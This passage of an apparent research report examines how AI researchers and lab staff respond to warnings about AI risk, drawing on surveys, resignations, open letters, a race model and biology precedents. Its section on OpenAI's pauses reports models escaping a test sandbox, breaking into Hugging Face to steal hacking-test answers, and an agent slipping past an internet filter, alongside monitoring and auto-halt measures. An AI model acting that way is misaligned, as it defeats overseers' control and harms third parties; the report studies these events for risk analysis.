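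| Other dangers are worse | Low severity, compared with those dangers | Some people know more about nuclear war or surveillance than about alignment |
| Companies will test their systems | Low threat, because somebody else has a remedy | Testing works well for most software |
| It isn't my problem | High response costs or low self-efficacy | Most researchers are experts in something else |
| I would need a specific question to work on | Low self-efficacy | Nobody had suggested one |

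The top three replies all make the threat seem smaller to the person giving them. In Witte's model, such people have no fear to control, like the householders who ignored radon. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk disagreements in ML* similarly describes the field as a whole as vaguely assuming that things will go well by default and that nothing needs to change without overwhelming evidence to the contrary, rather than as confident that AI is safe.

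The last two replies are what one would expect from people who accept some of the threat but lack efficacy. According to the model, they should control their fear by avoiding the subject, but there is little sign that they did. Gates emailed 86 people and 82 replied, including 11 of the 13 who had been interested but wanted to learn more or have a question to work on. Answering a short email takes much less courage than reading a detailed report on how AI might kill everyone, and people who wanted to avoid the subject may have declined the interview. Still, fewer would probably have replied if the conversations had left many of the researchers desperate to avoid the subject.

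None of these studies measured fear, so they can't rule out that it played a part. It is also hard to tell from conversation alone. The few professors Hobbhahn spoke to were more dismissive than students. He thought this might be because their status depended on their existing research, which would be a motive for denial, or because they had seen many earlier promises about AI come to nothing, which would be an evidence-based reason for doubt. They may also have given less weight to a student's opinion. Gates's data suggest the opposite about seniority, since researchers with more highly cited work were somewhat more likely to accept the arguments.

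Unfamiliarity explains some of the results better. The people who took new action after Gates's interviews were mostly new to alignment, and so were those who changed their estimates most at Harvard. In *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights*, researchers who had thought a lot about human-level AI were more sympathetic to alignment research than those who had not. But if unfamiliarity were the only obstacle, explaining the arguments should have persuaded most newcomers, and many of Gates's interviewees still disagreed after an hour. In notes on the first published transcripts, Gates suggests that established researchers need a real dialogue because they have to fit a new idea into a detailed picture of how the world works. Their disagreement could therefore reflect careful reasoning as much as resistance.

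An experiment inside a laboratory could separate these explanations. One group of engineers would receive a warning about their model, a second would receive the same warning and a specific test to run, a third would receive only the test, and the rest would receive an unrelated technical article. The experimenters would record who ran the test over the next month and who opened a later report about the danger. If fear is the obstacle, the warning alone should make engineers less likely to open the report, and adding the test should reverse this. If most engineers have not heard a good explanation of the danger, the warning alone should lead some of them to look for a test and run it. If they mainly lack a suitable task, as Gates's interviews suggest, the test should work almost as well without the warning.

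## What surveys of AI researchers and laboratory staff show

How engineers respond to a warning depends partly on what they already believe. Surveys can measure how dangerous AI researchers think their technology is and, less well, whether they think anyone can make it safer. Because the researchers who have heard warnings weren't chosen at random, surveys can't show what effect the warnings had. The two largest surveys seem to contradict each other about how worried researchers are.

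### Extinction as a probability and as a worry

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) describes a survey that AI Impacts, a research group, ran in October 2023. Its 2,778 participants had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. They had to assume that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and assign probabilities totalling 100% to five possible effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad ("e.g. human extinction"). The median probability for the worst outcome was 5%, and 38% of researchers gave it at least 10%. On another question, 70% said society should prioritize AI safety research more.

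*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 4,260 participants that University College London ran in the summer of 2024. One question was, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Existential risk made up 3.4% of the 3,718 answers, and alignment and control made up 4.0%. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

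Both results could come from the same people. Suppose an engineer thinks AI is 95% likely to spread misinformation and 10% likely to cause extinction. If a survey asks her for the probability of extinction, her answer puts her in the 38%. If it asks for her greatest worry, she may answer misinformation, which she sees every day. The second question also doesn't mention extinction, so she would have to think of it herself.

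In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 1,345 of the participants how much concern 11 scenarios deserved. For the spread of false information, 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme". A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with the wrong goals ranked seventh of the 11.

The 3.4% also depends on how the London team categorized answers. It counted advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety fears (1.6%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Adding these to existential risk and alignment gives 12%, or less if some answers fell into several categories. Some of those answers were probably not about catastrophe, so the true figure for catastrophic worries is between 3.4% and 12%. The participants also differed, because the London team emailed researchers with AI papers on a preprint site, including social scientists and people who only apply AI to other fields.

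Even so, the two results are hard to reconcile completely. A 5% chance of losing eight billion people is 400 million expected deaths. If researchers believed that estimate and worried in proportion to expected harm, extinction should have dominated the open answers. Perhaps they aren't very confident in the estimate, or seldom think about it. An open answer can't show whether an engineer avoids thinking about extinction or just seldom does.

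### How firmly researchers hold their estimates

Grace and colleagues also gave each participant one of three more direct questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment".

| Cause named in the question | Median | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 47% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |
| Human inability to control future AI | 10% | 51% |

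Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could cause extinction, so consistent answers would satisfy

$$P(\text{extinction through loss of control}) \le P(\text{extinction through AI})$$

The medians break this rule, but by less than they seem to. Most people answer in round numbers, and about half of each group gave at least 10%, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% when that share rises from 47% to 51%. Different people answered each question, so the four-point gap between the groups could be chance.

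Wording had a larger effect in research on human extinction from any cause. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, a 2025 forum post, describes a study in which people who answered in percentages put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 5%. Others answered in the form "1 in X" after seeing examples such as the chance of being killed by lightning. Their median was roughly 1 in 15 million, about 750,000 times lower.

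AI Impacts' *FAQ* replies that this effect has appeared only once. Someone who means one in a million would more naturally enter 0% or 1% than 5%, and many researchers gave figures well above 5%, which are hard to interpret as attempts to express a tiny probability. These points reasonably support the claim that researchers see some danger. But if lightning statistics can change an estimate so much, a single survey answer may be a poor guide to how threatened an engineer feels at work.

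Results also depend on who is asked. In Kestin and Soares's study, a Harvard audience answered a slightly adapted version of the same question, and its median answer before the talk was ten times the AI researchers' figure.

### Dietterich's objection

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked people to assume that machines will outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher accepts. He also thought that few participants were analyzing the risks carefully. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the survey asked about extinction without specifying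 how it would happen.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, answered that at least one survey should ask whether researchers take existential risk seriously. The results also weaken part of Dietterich's objection. The three direct questions did not ask respondents to assume that such machines will exist, yet between 41% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 38% when they had to assume this.

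His point about careful analysis is still valid, and AI Impacts largely accepts it, calling the answers rough estimates. But it matters less for this report than for a forecast of extinction, because an engineer's reaction to a warning depends on what she believes, even if she formed that belief carelessly.

People who refuse to answer could also distort the results. AI Impacts tried to limit this by paying participants and leaving risk out of the invitation. About 15% of those invited took part. Participants who had given little or no thought to the social effects of very advanced AI gave the same median of 5%, so committed campaigners can't have produced that figure. For the London survey, O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, based on the 7,595 people who started the survey out of 99,516 invited. AI Impacts puts the rate at 4%, based on the 4,260 people whose answers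 O'Donovan's team analysed.

In AI Impacts' surveys, the median probability researchers gave to an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2023, but the share who wanted society to prioritise safety research more rose from 49% to 70%. The 49% figure comes from only 167 people, recruited from fewer conferences. Still, support for this remedy seems to have grown even though the typical estimate of the threat did not, perhaps because safety research had become better known or more respectable.

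AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024 but had not published the results when it wrote its reply to critics. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports that in another, more recent survey, more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, only 35% had said that slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 39% chose faster progress. Researchers may have grown more cautious as AI improved, but the questions differ, and someone can want to delay the most powerful models and speed up medical AI.

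### An expert panel on 24 risks

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk between September and November 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts estimated how likely each risk was to cause a catastrophe by 2030, both if companies and governments carried on as before and if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce it.

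| Risk | Carrying on as before | With pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Competitive pressure between developers | 17% | 7% |
| Misaligned AI | 17% | 9% |

In the first scenario, the estimated chance of catastrophe was above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. But a "catastrophe" could mean a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or severe damage to something like democracy, so these figures are not estimates of extinction. Saeri and colleagues also warn that experts who volunteer for such a study may be unusually worried, and each rated only the risks in their own area.

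The gap between the columns is a rough measure of response efficacy. On average, these experts thought ordinary precautions would nearly halve the risk from misaligned AI, which is far from fatalism, although they still expected a substantial risk to remain. The measure covers action by whole industries and governments, and an engineer might believe that government action would help without believing that her own tests would. Saeri and colleagues also did not ask which precautions would work.

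### Can engineers do anything, and is it their job?

The surveys contain much less about efficacy than about danger. These are the closest results for four beliefs that could affect whether an engineer acts:

| Belief | Nearest result | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| People can slow AI development | 51% of the London participants called human-level AI inevitable, and 24% disagreed | Something inevitable can still be delayed |
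| Alignment is solvable | In 2023, 57% called it harder than other problems in AI | A hard problem may still be solvable |
| Engineers can influence their employers | Most London participants thought industry had too much say over research priorities | Most worked in universities, and the question was not about their own employers |
| Developers are responsible for what AI does | Two thirds of the London participants agreed | They may have had companies in mind, or other people |

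O'Donovan and colleagues found that people who thought human-level AI inevitable were more likely than others to name existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry (5% versus 1%). They were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. These two findings may concern different people, so together they don't establish fatalism. About 95% of those who thought human-level AI inevitable named some other worry, and they may simply have been enthusiastic about the technology.

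The answers about responsibility are also mixed. Two thirds of the London participants thought that creators of AI systems should be responsible for the systems' effects, but nearly a quarter of the open answers blamed misuse, overuse or uncritical use by others. The team sees some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which scientists take responsibility for research and everyone else takes responsibility for how people use it. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the first report on the same survey, found that researchers and the public disagree about who should be responsible for using AI safely. The experts in the Delphi study gave companies that develop general-purpose AI one of the highest responsibility ratings. But that rating combined duty, ability and causal influence, so a high score could mean that developers ought to reduce the risk, can reduce it, or cause it.

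Blaming users can be a form of moral disengagement, psychologists' term for how people excuse their part in a harm. Many participants in an interview study, *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026), favoured unrestricted AI development and avoided moral questions, some because they thought such questions lay outside the scope of technological development. Others defended AI as a remedy for harm done by humans. An engineer who blames users might be excusing herself, or she might honestly believe that criminals, not toolmakers, are to blame for crime. Asking her whether a competitor is responsible when criminals misuse its model could test whether she applies the same standard to others.

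### Fear and silence inside the laboratories

Most London participants worked in universities, so the survey gives only a limited view of companies. Participants in companies were more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI, which could be a sign of defensiveness. But Karanam reports that the share naming existential risk was about the same in industry as in universities. This is evidence against the idea that a stake in the product leads to denial, but it is weak because at most about 30 people outside universities gave that answer.

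Interviews give similar results. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025, including staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. University researchers were more sceptical than laboratory researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. If having a stake in AI usually led people to deny its dangers, one might expect laboratory researchers to be more sceptical, though belief in explosive growth can also flatter people who are trying to bring it about.

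In 2026 laboratory staff began to speak more openly about fear. *AI staff are 'genuinely frightened,' ex-Anthropic researcher says* (The News International, 2026) reports one former employee's account of his colleagues. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) notes that important staff who remained at the company publicly endorsed his warning. In November, *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (Marcus, 2026) drew attention to an Axios report about dozens of worried employees. These accounts show that some people building these systems are afraid, but not how many, since frightened employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than calm ones do. Neither these accounts nor the large surveys measured distress or burnout.

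Some AI workers may keep quiet about risk for reasons that have little to do with fear of AI. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) describes a study in which AI workers did not raise their safety concerns in meetings because they feared for their reputations. An observer might mistake such an engineer for a sceptic or a fatalist, when she sees the danger and knows what she would like to say. In protection motivation theory, this means the response cost of speaking up is too high. A manager could reduce it by asking everyone for written concerns before the meeting.

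### Concern without action

The surveys mostly asked for opinions, so they provide little evidence of what researchers did. In the 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues summarised Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI may give people exactly what they ask for rather than what they want. More than half of participants (54%) called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, but they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems in AI. Many may have thought there was plenty of time, since participants as a group gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047.

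The wish for more safety research was also about what society should do. An engineer can consistently want governments to fund this research and expect other people to do it while she continues with her own project. This gap between wanting the research and doing it resembles the gap in Gates's interviews between changed beliefs and new action at work.

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) quote the head of Anthropic as giving a 10–25% chance of a catastrophe "on the scale of human civilization", and report that Elon Musk has indicated he is taking part in the race because it would happen without him. They describe such company leaders as facing a collective action problem, in which nobody gains by stopping alone. This explanation supports the campaign for a worldwide halt run by their publisher,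 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. But "it would happen without me" is also a convenient excuse. Leaders who use it that way will probably object even to a binding rule that stops every company at once, which leaders who mean it should welcome.

### Why low concern and inaction do not prove denial

Suppose a laboratory surveyed 100 of its engineers and got these results:

| | Does safety work | Does none |
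|---|---|---|
| Worried about catastrophe | 20 | 20 |
| Not worried | 6 | 54 |

Half of the worried engineers do safety work, compared with a tenth of the others, but several explanations would produce the same table. The 54 engineers in the last cell may be suppressing their fear, as the idea of fear control suggests, or they may never have found the warnings plausible enough to be afraid. Safety work could also cause worry by exposing engineers to troubling results that their colleagues never see. Or both could depend on something else, such as how closely an engineer works with the most capable models.

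Staff turnover can also make survey results misleading. Suppose 60 of a laboratory's 120 engineers are worried, and then 20 of those 60 resign. The share of engineers who are worried falls from 50% to 40%, although nobody has changed their mind.

Dismissive answers don't show whether researchers are in denial either. In 2023, 55% of researchers said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. That answer might be defensive, but many people do misunderstand AI. Unfamiliarity with AI safety, which Field linked to low concern, is also a simpler explanation than suppressed fear.

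To detect fear control, a researcher would have to survey the same engineers at least twice and ask about fear and efficacy as well as danger. The researcher would then compare engineers who began equally worried but differed in how much they thought they could do. If fear control is at work, concern should fall further among those who thought they could do little, even when both groups have seen the same news about AI. A fall in concern among the most frightened engineers would not be enough evidence, because people who give extreme answers tend to give more moderate ones the next time anyway.

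## What engineers and laboratories have done after warnings

Surveys mostly record opinions, but company statements, resignation letters and news reports sometimes show what people did after a particular warning. These cases have no comparison group, and the people involved usually had several possible reasons for acting, such as money, the law or an embarrassing incident. But they had to give something up to act, unlike people answering a survey.

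### OpenAI's pauses

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the models used a previously unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the hacking test they were taking. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before OpenAI traced it to its own models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called it the first security breach he had experienced "viscerally" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

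OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company responded by immediately stopping its most capable models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. On 7 August it concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

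During the pause, staff isolated untrusted code more strictly and extended monitoring of the models. If the new monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, and OpenAI wrote that the security changes had caused "great cost and delays".

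The second pause followed a smaller incident on 20 September, when an agent that should have searched only a stored copy of the web found a gap in OpenAI's internet filter and reached a public chatbot. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company admitting that it had assumed this was impossible in its safety case, a written argument for why the training was safe. OpenAI stopped the agent's training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It resumed training on 1 October with internet access blocked, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

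OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out safeguards for research, internal use and public release. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) reports that models now train offline, a job stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and staff can halt a research job's output within 35 seconds.

In both cases the staff knew what had gone wrong, had something specific to fix and could test whether the fix worked, like the developer who replaces the unsafe line on her login page. These are good conditions for danger control. But keeping a model off the internet doesn't change what it will try to do. OpenAI also extended its alignment training, though it is much harder to check whether that worked.

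Earlier, more general warnings may have helped as well. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its April 2025 version, required safeguards during development for any model that reached a "Critical" level of capability. When Astra seemed to approach that level, staff could apply an existing rule instead of inventing a response while alarmed. The company had also dealt with a smaller problem before. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing tests had missed. Staff then used the failures to design new tests.

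The clearest sign that individual researchers mattered came on 28 September, when OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's researchers had voiced concerns about security, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company needed to balance this against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". A delay like this can raise response efficacy throughout a company, because staff learn that voicing a concern can postpone a release.

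All three decisions have other explanations. The announcement about GPT-6.1 Astra came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump. The wider September pause came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Politicians were also pressing the companies. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on laboratories to work together to slow development.

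Money could have mattered too. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause with rival laboratories in September, when OpenAI was so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 plan. A company that short of computing power gives up less by training more slowly. Political pressure and the shortage could explain why OpenAI wanted to look cautious, but they are a weaker explanation for why it spent so much on changes that outsiders could hardly see.

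The pauses changed how OpenAI trained its models more than whether it trained them. On 28 August, ten days after announcing the first pause, it began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra, Nolan reports. Anthropic did not copy the August pause, arguing that its guardrails prevented the misbehaviour that might require one, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That may have been a sound technical judgment, but Anthropic's models had also broken out of test environments that summer, so one would want to see the evidence.

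### Leaving and speaking out

Geoffrey Hinton, who had spent decades developing neural networks, left Google in the spring of 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told The New York Times that he had once thought machines would take 30 to 50 years or more to become smarter than people, and that the technology's progress had changed his mind. He couldn't stop the industry, but he was famous enough that a public warning from him would reach governments. He was also 75 and said he was getting too old for technical work, so he gave up less by leaving than a young engineer would. When asked about his part in creating AI, he gave "the normal excuse: If I hadn't done it, somebody else would have."

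In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together led OpenAI's superintelligence alignment team, resigned from the company. OpenAI had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get enough computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic that month to continue the same kind of research, while Sutskever founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence. Leaving let Leike keep working on the danger where he thought he would have more support. Sutskever might have found it hard to stay in any case, because he had voted to dismiss Altman six months earlier.

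Pay is a common reason for staying silent, but it did not keep Daniel Kokotajlo silent when he resigned from OpenAI in April 2024. He had lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as its systems approached human abilities. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI dropped the condition after press reports, and he kept his shares. He later founded the AI Futures Project, which published the November 2026 warning described at the start of this report.

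Kokotajlo was also one of 13 current and former laboratory employees who published an open letter in June 2024, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". The signatories asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbade criticism over risk, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with boards and regulators, and not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed. In protection motivation theory's terms, they wanted to lower the response cost of speaking up. Six signed anonymously, including four who still worked at OpenAI.

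A much larger letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July 2026. A copy of that day's list (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories from the leading AI companies. Signing had become safer, and 267 of these signatories (24%) were anonymous, compared with nearly half in 2024. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also signed, and Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

The letter was also easier to agree with because it made no demands of the signatories' own employers. According to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing AI development. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Nolan that the signatories he had spoken to wanted the option of a pause, not a pause itself. Some went further in their own names. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, wrote: "To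 survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." The letter shows that many staff believed in collective action, or were at least willing to endorse it when their managers did, but it can't show how many would have supported halting their own projects.

Researchers have continued to resign. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic leaving publicly within about a week in February 2026. Colleagues have said the most about the resignation of Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had spent three years on pretraining, the stage in which models learn from vast amounts of data. *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because he thought it more cautious, then left the industry in September. He believed no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses humans without government intervention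 or a coordinated slowdown.

So Coxon concluded that he couldn't reduce the danger from inside a company, not that it was unavoidable. He also stopped helping to make models more capable, whereas Leike's departure left OpenAI with one fewer safety researcher. If either company easily replaced Coxon, his main effect was through publicity. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already called for regulation, agreed with his concerns. A financial motive for his timing seems unlikely, because Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion.

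### Building AI in order to make it safer

Other people responded to the danger by starting laboratories. Scher and colleagues quote Altman, who in early 2015 called superintelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". In May he told Elon Musk, in an email later made public in a lawsuit, that almost certainly nothing could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He helped to found OpenAI at the end of that year.

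OpenAI said in its founding announcement that a leading research institution should put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests. In its 2018 charter, it tried to address the danger of a race in advance by promising that if a careful project with similar values came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start helping it.

Several OpenAI employees, including Amodei, left around the end of 2020 and founded Anthropic. In its *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company argued that much safety research requires the most capable models, because some problems appear only in them. It also reported that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but chose to use it for safety research before releasing it. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic opened Claude to the public the following March, explaining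 that the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed. The delay may have slowed the race a little but did not stop it, and Anthropic's staff might understandably have doubted that waiting longer would achieve much.

Founding a laboratory for these reasons is danger control in intent, because the founders accepted that the threat was grave and chose an action they expected to reduce it. But Witte's model predicts whether people will try to reduce a danger, not whether they will succeed. A new laboratory attracts investment, trains people who may later join competitors, and gives existing laboratories another reason to hurry. If OpenAI's founders were afraid of Google, and Anthropic's founders were dissatisfied with OpenAI, each group could add a more careful company and still speed up the race between laboratories.

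The laboratories defend themselves by arguing that somebody would have built these systems anyway, and that a careful company at the front can study dangerous models early, show competitors which precautions are practical and advise governments from experience. Anthropic can point to its disclosure in April 2026 that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, had found security flaws that people had missed for almost two decades. Axios reports that in June Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. A campaign group without such a model could not have made the disclosure, and its call for a way to pause might have had less influence.

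The same reasoning can weaken a company's commitment to stop. In February 2026 Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. According to The Straits Times, the company argued that less cautious rivals would dominate the industry if it paused alone. This may be true, but it would be equally true at almost any level of danger, so engineers have reason to ask what evidence would lead the company to stop.

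### When fear does not stop a race

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, presents a mathematical model in which two competitors race to deploy a very powerful AI system. Let *V* be the value of the prize, *π* the chance that the system is safe, *D* the loss each side suffers in a catastrophe, *I* the cost of deploying and *S* the share of the prize that goes to the loser. The two expected payoffs are

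$$\text{going first} = (1-S)\pi V - (1-\pi)D - I$$

$$\text{going second} = S\pi V - (1-\pi)D$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives the advantage of going first:

$$(1-2S)\pi V - I$$

The loss from a catastrophe, *D*, cancels out because both sides suffer it whoever deploys. In this invented example, the prize is worth 100, deployment costs 10 and the winner takes everything. In the first two rows, both sides have a 50% chance of building a safe system. In the last two, a company believes its own chance is 60% and its rival's is 50%.

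| Chance of safety (own, rival's) | Loss in a catastrophe | Going first | Going second | Advantage of going first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 50% | 200 | −60 | −100 | 40 |
| 50%, 50% | 2,000 | −960 | −1,000 | 40 |
| 60%, 50% | 200 | −30 | −100 | 70 |
| 60%, 50% | 2,000 | −750 | −1,000 | 250 |

A catastrophe ten times worse makes no difference to the decision in the first two rows, but it gives the company a stronger motive to go first in the last two. Tan calls this extra motive a "saviour premium" and observes that the people who are most worried and trust themselves most have the strongest reason to hurry. For a company that thought its rival was safer, greater worry would instead be a stronger reason to let the rival lead, as OpenAI promised to do in its charter.

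Every payoff in the table is negative, and both sides would be better off at zero if neither deployed. They deploy anyway because each expects the other to. Fear therefore fails to stop the race when all of these conditions hold:

- the rival will deploy at about the same time if the company waits
- a catastrophe would harm both sides equally, whoever caused it
- the rival's system would be no safer than the company's own
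- winning is worth enough more than losing to cover the cost of deployment

If the first condition fails, fear can matter again. Suppose the rival is two years behind, and two more years of safety research would raise its chance of building a safe system from 50% to 80%. If the loss from an unsafe system is 200, the company's expected net loss is 0.2 × 200 = 40 if it goes second, compared with 60 if it goes first. If the loss is 2,000, these figures rise to 400 and 960, so greater fear gives the company a stronger reason to wait. Tan's comparison omits this effect because it assumes that both sides would deploy at the same time.

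The race may also not have gone that far. Tan contrasts this model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), which describes an earlier stage where both sides can still choose to cooperate. Restraint becomes stable in that model once the harm from a misaligned system exceeds the advantage of being first, because neither side then gains by breaking the agreement. The two models differ mainly on whether each side can count on the other to hold back, which can't be determined from a warning about the size of the catastrophe.

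Tan proposes changing the payoffs instead. Each company would deposit money and lose it if it deployed an unsafe system. Its rival would not share that loss, so the loss would not cancel out. In the first row of the table, a penalty of 100 with a 50% chance of being due would cost 50 on average, more than the advantage of 40. Sharing the prize equally would also remove the reason to rush. Neither measure is easy to arrange, and no company could deposit enough to cover human extinction.

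The model also predicts that smaller disasters will not stop a race. OpenAI's two pauses partly fit that prediction, because the company resumed training each time, but they also show that a company will accept some delay while racing. The model describes the decision to deploy a world-changing system, so it has little bearing on whether an engineer should spend a week testing a current AI system.

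Developers describe their own reasons in terms close to this logic. Nolan reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic and wrote in a personal capacity, said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors. Marks added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are." His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Both still work there. They may consider their safety work useful even if they think the race will continue whatever they do, and that would not be fatalism.

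Coxon, who worked at both companies, thought that OpenAI's staff had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's understood them but were "locked in a race to get there first". If he is right, both companies raced even though their staff perceived the threat very differently. This is one former employee's impression, and the companies differ in many other ways. But it suggests that persuading a laboratory's staff of the danger would not be enough to stop it racing if they also believe that stopping is useless unless others stop too. The London survey found that about half of AI researchers consider human-level AI inevitable.

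### Two cases of restraint in biology

Biologists have twice held back from research they could do or were working towards. In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in some animals into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Another scientist, Robert Pollack, phoned to object that the altered bacteria might infect people, and Berg postponed the experiment. By 1974 new methods had made it much easier to join DNA from different species. Berg and ten colleagues then asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, or that would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.

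As far as anyone knows, researchers observed the pause. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced it with rules that matched precautions to risk. For the riskier experiments, scientists would need better sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. A biologist who worried about an experiment could therefore take precautions instead of abandoning it or carrying on as before.

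The scientists at Asilomar had other motives besides fear of infection. Lawyers at the meeting told them they could be liable if somebody fell ill, and many wanted to write their own rules before politicians did. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and could withdraw funding from laboratories that broke them.

The other case concerns mirror bacteria, which nobody has made. Many molecules of life have mirror-image forms, called left-handed and right-handed, and living things use only one form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that immune systems might fail to recognise such an organism and that viruses that kill bacteria could not infect it. It might spread through people, animals and plants with little to stop it.

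The scientists recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria unless new evidence showed they were safe, and that funders refuse to pay for the work. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and changed direction after studying the risks. She and others could still study individual mirror molecules, which can't reproduce and may make longer-lasting medicines. The sacrifice was limited, because a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away and nobody was selling one. It is too early to know whether everyone will hold back once mirror bacteria become easier to make.

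| | Recombinant DNA | Mirror bacteria | The most capable AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people would stop | Two named kinds of experiment | Making a living mirror cell | No agreed limit |
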